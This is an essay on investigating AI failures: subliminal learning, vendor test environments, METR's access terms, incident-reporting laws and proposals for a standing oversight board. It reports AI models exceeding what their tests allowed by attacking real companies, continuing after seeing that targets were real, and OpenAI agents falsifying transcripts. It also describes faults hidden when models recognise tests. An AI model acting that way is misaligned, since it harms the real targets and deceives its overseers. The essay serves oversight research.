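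Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Most experiments use LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and they consider it fragile. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reject the claim that the effect is a LoRA artifact. They agree that full training on about 26,000 lists of numbers barely passed on a love of cats, with 3% of answers naming cats compared with 87% for the smallest add-on. But other ways of restricting how much the model changes also strengthened the effect, and so did more data. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect with full training, in a small model.

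This fragility can also hide a failure from an investigator. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction said it was Qwen. An investigator who tested it only under the Qwen instruction would have missed the preference.

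These experiments mostly involve pet preferences, and nobody has shown that any of the 2026 break-ins spread between models in this way. Still, the experiments justify asking which model wrote the training data. If a faulty model wrote some of it, an investigator should test the models trained on it, starting with those that share the faulty model's base, under the instructions used in their training. Removing every visible example of the fault from the data is not enough to show that these models are free of it.

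### Two faults in vote-counting software

Election officials usually know which version of a program each county uses, so they can trace a software fault from place to place. In November 2008, Humboldt County, California, let volunteers rescan all its ballots on an ordinary commercial scanner. The volunteers counted the images with software one of them had written and found that the official results lacked 197 ballots from one precinct in Eureka.

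The ballots had disappeared in GEMS, a counting program from Premier Election Solutions, formerly Diebold Election Systems. When an operator deleted one batch of ballots, the program sometimes also dropped the first batch it had scanned, known as deck 0. In March 2009 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, reported the findings to the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems. The county had used version 1.18.19, as had San Luis Obispo and Santa Barbara counties, also in California.

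Premier had known about the fault since 2004. The company had corrected it in a later version and told users of the old one how to avoid it, but the official in charge of Humboldt's 2008 election did not know about the fault. The corrected version protects only the people who install it, so an investigator needs to know which versions are still in use as well as which have the fault.

Bowen's office also found that the program's log did not record the deletion of batches. At a state hearing, Premier acknowledged that no version of GEMS logged these deletions. The logging gap that had hidden the fault was therefore much more widespread than the fault. Bowen withdrew the state's approval of version 1.18.19.

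The second case occurred in Williamson County, Tennessee, in October 2021. When the polls closed, the totals printed by seven of the county's 18 Dominion scanners did not match the number of ballots they had scanned. The county recounted the ballots on a central scanner, and the EAC investigated.

Voters had used machines that printed their choices with a QR code for a scanner to read. According to the EAC's 2022 report, a scanner could misread a code in a way that marked the ballot as provisional, meaning that officials must check the voter's eligibility before counting it. The software then failed to clear the mark, so it treated every later ballot as provisional and left those ballots out of its printed total. Dominion traced this to faulty code in two certified versions of its system, D-Suite 5.5-B and 5.5-C. Every place using either version was therefore at risk, even if its totals had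 always matched, because the fault had no effect until a scanner misread a code in this way.

Both programs left valid ballots out of a total and both had passed official testing, but they came from different companies and had unrelated faults. In both places, people discovered the problem by comparing the program's figures with the paper ballots, in Humboldt through a full recount and in Williamson just by counting the ballots. Comparing two copies of the same program would not have revealed either fault.

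### The Airbus recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose down, injuring several people, and diverted to Florida. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. It identified about 6,000 A320-family aircraft that might be affected, more than half of those in service. European regulators ordered airlines to deal with the problem before the aircraft carried passengers again.

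The concern was a recent software version in the computer that controls the aircraft's elevators and ailerons. Most airlines could address it in a few hours by restoring the previous version, but some older aircraft needed different hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

Regulators described the computer's malfunction as only a possible contributing factor, but it was sensible to act before they were certain because the repair was quick and the danger was serious. The speed of the recall depended on airlines having records of which computer and software each aircraft carried. A company that uses an AI model through a name such as "latest" may not know which version answered its customers last month, so a developer issuing a similar recall would have to work that out for the company.

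The event resembles the sudden descent of Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, which also followed corrupted data. That aircraft was a different Airbus model with different computers and software, so the resemblance is a reason to check for a common cause rather than evidence of one.

### One testing partner, several developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from its testing partner Irregular, which was also involved in test incidents at Meta and Google in 2026. In Meta's case, a model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The outlet had earlier described the pattern as three breaches at three labs involving the same vendor.

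In all of Anthropic's incidents, the models had an open internet connection, were told they had none, and ran without the safeguards of released products. The incidents involved different models, fictional scenarios and routes to a real target, and the models reacted differently to signs that the target was real. The shared supplier is a strong reason to look for the same open connection and false instruction in Meta's and Google's cases, but it does not prove that either was present.

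The Next Web is only half right to conclude that the fault lies in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than in four independent model failures. The supplier helps explain why the models could reach the internet, but not why they kept attacking after seeing evidence that their targets were real. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, so an investigator who looked only for connections left open by mistake would have missed their attack on Hugging Face.

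The four incidents are also harder to interpret without knowing what share of Anthropic's tests the partner supplied. If it supplied 90% of them and incidents were equally likely in every test, all four would come from the partner's tests about 66% of the time. If it supplied 25%, that would happen about 0.4% of the time. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of runs for each supplier.

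Irregular is in the best position to trace the problem, because it knows which customers received similar environments. Anthropic said in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. A dated list of every environment with the wrong connection would be useful, because each developer could compare it with its own transcripts. Contracts may prevent a supplier from telling one customer about another's tests, but the supplier can still warn each customer privately.

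### Comparing versions to date a fault

An investigator can often find when a fault first appeared by giving the same inputs to a series of versions. If the fault persists once it appears, the investigator doesn't need to test them all. With 64 consecutive checkpoints, the investigator tests one in the middle, moves to the earlier half if it fails or the later half if it passes, and repeats. Six tests are enough to find the first faulty checkpoint. The changes made just before it, such as a new reward environment, are the best places to look for the cause, and the search should include every other model that received those changes.

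Each test must include enough runs to detect the fault. If a faulty checkpoint fails 12% of the time, it will pass 50 runs in a row only about once in 600 attempts, so 50 runs per test, or 300 for all six tests, should be enough. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, the investigator needs about 3,000 runs per test and still has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a faulty checkpoint. The investigator would then date the fault too late and examine the wrong changes. Testing a few checkpoints on either side of the apparent start takes little extra work, helps catch this error, and may also reveal a fault that comes and goes.

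To compare versions of a model, investigators must test them in the same situation. Anthropic's early hope that its newer models behaved better was based on three models in three different scenarios, and Anthropic warned that this was not a controlled comparison.

A newer version may also pass because a repair has hidden the fault:

- the developer trained the model on the known case, so it avoids that case but fails in similar ones;
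- the model has become better at recognising tests;
- the test uses different instructions from those that bring out the fault, as with the student that liked wolves;
- a new harness blocks the harmful action, although the model still attempts it.

Blocking the action in the harness can be good protection, but that protection is lost if someone uses the model outside that harness. To find out whether the fault was repaired or only hidden, the investigator should run the old version alongside the new one. If the old version also passes, the test no longer triggers the fault, so the new version's result is not evidence of a repair. If the old version still fails, the investigator should try variations that the developer did not use in the repair, under the original instructions and in both harnesses.

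Even a fair comparison can't prove that a fault is gone. If the old version failed in 24 of 200 runs and the new one in none of 200, the fault has become much less common, but by the rule of three the new version could still fail in up to about 1.5% of runs.

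## Who can order an investigation and set its terms

As of December 2026, an outsider usually needs a developer's permission to search its records for related failures. The European Commission can demand some of this evidence, but officials in California and New York have few powers under their AI laws beyond receiving a report. Most of what an investigation can find therefore depends on terms the developer has agreed to.

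### The parts of independence

An investigation can be independent in one respect and not in another. An invited evaluator is an outside expert invited by the developer, as METR was by OpenAI. A paid auditor works for a fee and usually checks the developer against a standard. A statutory investigator gets its powers from a law. The table describes a typical case of each.

| Question | Invited evaluator | Paid auditor | Statutory investigator |
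|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry? | The developer | The developer, or a law that requires audits | The investigator or a public official |
| Who sets the scope? | Both sides negotiate, but the developer can refuse | The contract or a published standard | The investigator, within the law |
| Who chooses the evidence? | The developer offers it, and the evaluator can ask for more | The auditor asks for it, and can withhold approval | The investigator, who can compel it |
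| Who pays? | Donors or the developer | The developer | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry |
| Who may redact the report? | The developer, within agreed limits | Usually the developer | The investigator, following secrecy laws |
| Who decides on publication? | Whoever the agreement names | The developer, unless a law requires publication | The investigator |

Scope and evidence matter most in a search for related failures. METR took no fee from OpenAI but could not look for a wider pattern, because the agreed scope excluded it. An auditor paid by OpenAI to examine every test since May might have found more. Payment has more effect on whether readers should believe the result, since an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

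Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies, though the companies still pay those firms. AI auditing has no equivalent board yet.

An investigator that refuses payment from AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. METR is funded by donations and accepts neither money from AI companies nor gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it gets free access to the companies' models and needs them to grant access again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need for good relations affected the work, including which redactions METR contested. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to be so selective about which disputes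 to pursue.

### What evaluators could publish in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the team received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those Anthropic's risk assessment teams use. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

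Anthropic's independent evaluators work at three levels. Those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

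Anthropic gave up the right to block METR from publishing. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. If these terms also cover METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins, they are far better than the ones OpenAI set in July.

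METR's other work that autumn came out under stricter terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. A pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

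In mid-October, METR published a statement of its approach to working with AI companies. Under its redaction terms, as METR applied them in November, a company may remove non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did so and say whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. This is close to a search for related failures, and it could begin before any scandal.

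| METR's work | What the company could do to the public report | What METR could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Veto it or redact any part | That there were none |
| Pilot review at OpenAI, summary published in October | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether the findings depended on them |
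| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October | Ask for removals in a few narrow categories | What kind they were, and whether they were justified |

The November assessment shows the limits of the right to describe redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers know that the evidence exists and that METR found it persuasive, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

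METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic under these terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepts that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Letting a developer redact evidence therefore does less damage than letting it veto conclusions.

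Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable for a report about what speeds up AI research but much weaker for a report on incidents, because a competitor would learn very little from a list of the months, environments and versions searched.

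Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on judgements that nobody else can examine. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a company has followed them. Outsiders need to see the evidence to find out which methods work. The same is true of methods for finding missed failures, since it is rarely known what share of those failures they find.

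Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams of them. He is right about a general audit, but a search that starts from one known fault is a smaller job. Six people could sample discarded transcripts and have planted failures tested in a few weeks.

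### What the law lets officials demand

The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators can get access through the model's usual interface or other technical means, including its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

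This is the nearest thing to a statutory investigation of a frontier model, but it has two gaps. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model but does not mention entering a developer's offices or interviewing its staff, which is how METR learned about OpenAI's earlier message boards. It also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and two of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model and an early checkpoint. A developer could argue that the Commission has no right to examine such models. The Commission could reply that their faults may have carried over into products.

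The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a provider must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died and 2 if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This last requirement would protect evidence that developers now often lose. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so few providers have to follow these rules yet.

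California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act does not give the office power to open an investigation. The attorney general can sue large developers that break the law, and can use ordinary legal powers to obtain documents. The Act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and officials could first hear of a failure from them.

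The definition excludes many of the failures described so far. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident counts if unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents did falsify transcripts, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so there is a case for reporting the attack. A lawyer could argue against reporting it, and Anthropic's break-ins would be even harder to fit into the definition.

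New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will therefore learn of some incidents sooner than California, but the reports will cover the same narrow set of incidents and won't reveal others.

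| Law | Compelling records | Sending investigators | Requiring a search for related failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, with fines for refusal | Experts can test the model, but the Act mentions no right to enter offices | No explicit duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | National authorities can inspect under product-safety rules | The provider must investigate the incident, but has no explicit duty to look for others |
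| California's SB 53 | Only through the attorney general's ordinary powers | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly through the attorney general's ordinary powers | No general right | No |

California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would instead have state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that could choose among these paid auditors might pick the least demanding, so the state would need to check their work. The questions in the table matter for any such scheme, including Illinois's SB 315. An annual audit does little to help find unnoticed failures if the auditor can't return after an incident and ask for records that the audit left out.

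Officials also have powers that predate AI laws. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it suspects that a company has deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, and committees of Congress can issue subpoenas. Officials can use these powers to get records that a developer would not volunteer. But lawyers use them to find out whether someone broke the law or misled the public. A company that expects a penalty is unlikely to point out failures that nobody has asked about.

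### Federal bills and the White House accord

Members of Congress responded to the OpenAI incident with proposals for independent oversight. In early September, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express described two of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would also create a way to shut down dangerous models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not know, because companies report such things voluntarily.

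Mandatory reporting would only partly help with his problem. OpenAI could not have reported posts on a German wiki that its responders did not know about. A law aimed at related failures would have to require a company to search for them after a serious incident and let an outsider judge whether the search was wide enough, as the NRC does with nuclear plants.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging, among other measures, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also lets the companies choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements could both satisfy it even though they differ greatly.

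### A permanent board, and the one that closed

Aviation has permanent investigators, and many people want the same for AI. A standing board would have staff, legal powers and agreed procedures before the next failure. On the first day, it could order a developer to keep its transcripts. METR, by contrast, was still negotiating terms with OpenAI more than a week after the company disclosed its part in the attack. A board could also trace a fault from one company to another. After the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, it could have asked Irregular for a list of its test environments and compared the list with all three developers' records.

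Setting up an inquiry after the event takes longer. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, largely because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. The government opened an inquiry in 2020 but did not give it the power to compel evidence until 2021. The first volume of its final report came out in July 2025.

The US has already tried a standing board for cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2022. Its members, government officials and experts from private companies, kept their usual jobs while they served. The board had no power to compel evidence.

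The Board's best-known inquiry concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. In its April 2024 report, the Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft cooperated, and its president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

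The inquiry also corrected the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had said that the hackers probably got the key from a file saved after a computer crashed. Microsoft later found no evidence that the file had contained the key, but it did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Outsiders who can keep asking for months are more likely to expose a mistaken diagnosis than a team with six days. Even so, neither Microsoft nor the Board ever established how the hackers got the key.

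The Board also limited its own scope. In January 2024, during the inquiry, Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to Russia had broken into its corporate email. The Board found this troubling but treated it as outside the review. So an independent investigator can leave out a failure that may be related, even without pressure from the company. The law creating an AI board should put a second failure at the same developer within scope unless the board publicly explains why it isn't.

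The Board's main weakness was its limited independence from the government. Biden ordered it to start with the hacking campaign that had used the software company SolarWinds to get into federal agencies, but officials instead had it study a flaw in Log4j, a common piece of software. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including the Board. The Board was then investigating how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telecommunications companies, and it did not finish.

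The Microsoft report is good evidence that a board can produce a critical account of a powerful company even without the power to compel evidence. But Microsoft may have cooperated because the US government was both a victim and a major customer, and a developer with less to lose could refuse. The Board's end shows that an executive order is a poor legal basis for such a body. To make an AI board harder to close in the middle of an investigation, Congress would have to create it by law, with fixed terms for its members and its own budget.

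### Objections to a board

Developers worry about trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues in the New York Times report republished by The Indian Express that access to AI is possible because investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. A board could read training records in confidence and publish only the cause and how far it extended. Readers would still have to trust the board about what it withheld, as they do with METR, but the company under investigation would not choose what to remove.

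Security is a harder problem. A board that copied models and attack transcripts to its own computers would give thieves another target, and a report could reveal a flaw before anyone had repaired it. Investigators can avoid most of these risks by working on the developer's premises, as they did in OpenAI's pilot, and by delaying publication of unrepaired flaws. They should still keep digital fingerprints of the evidence elsewhere so that the developer can't alter the evidence unnoticed.

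Few people know enough about frontier models to investigate them, and many of them work for the developers. The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on industry experts, which created conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair was a Google executive, so another member had to fill that role in the inquiry into Microsoft, a competitor. An AI board would probably need a small permanent staff that could call in specialists and direct their work, much as the NTSB does with manufacturers. A staff that size could handle only a few investigations a year, so the board would need published criteria for choosing them.

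A board could also slow repairs if engineers had to wait for its permission to change anything. It should be able to require a copy of the system but not to control when the developer fixes the original. Repairs might be delayed even more because the developer's engineers who understand the fault would be busy answering questions about it.

I expect candour to be the one objection that good drafting can't resolve, because a company has to assume that other people will use what it writes down.

 

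After a data breach, the bank Capital One commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank to give that report to people suing it over the breach. An AI developer's lawyers could respond to this risk by advising against writing such reports at all. In aviation, US law addresses the problem by barring courts from using the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. An AI board's conclusions could have the same protection, as long as victims could still get the logs and other underlying facts.

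Frightening staff into silence would leave many incidents unreported, because automated monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. A board could accept such reports in confidence and use them to decide where to search.

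### Insurers as investigators

Insurers could require an investigation without a new law. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving an AI agent. They also want insurers to approve specialist investigators in advance and build a shared database of incidents. Several contributors work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but they are right that a business that wants its claim paid has a strong reason to keep its logs.

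The shared database could be the most useful part for finding related failures. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If an agent built on one of those models makes the same mistake at a law firm, a bank and a shop, each business sees only its own accident, but an insurer with all three claims might see a pattern.

An insurer would investigate a narrower question than a public board would, though. The insurer needs to know what caused the loss, whether the policy covers it and who else might have to pay. It has little reason to pay for a search of transcripts from customers it doesn't insure, or to publish what it finds. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to consider excluding losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model, since one such failure could produce thousands of claims at once. That exclusion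 would remove the insurer's incentive to investigate the failures that spread furthest.

Break-ins during a developer's own tests might never lead to a claim. An insurer could still require, as a condition of the developer's liability policy, that the developer keep its test transcripts for a fixed period and, after any serious incident, pay for a wider search by an investigator the insurer chooses.
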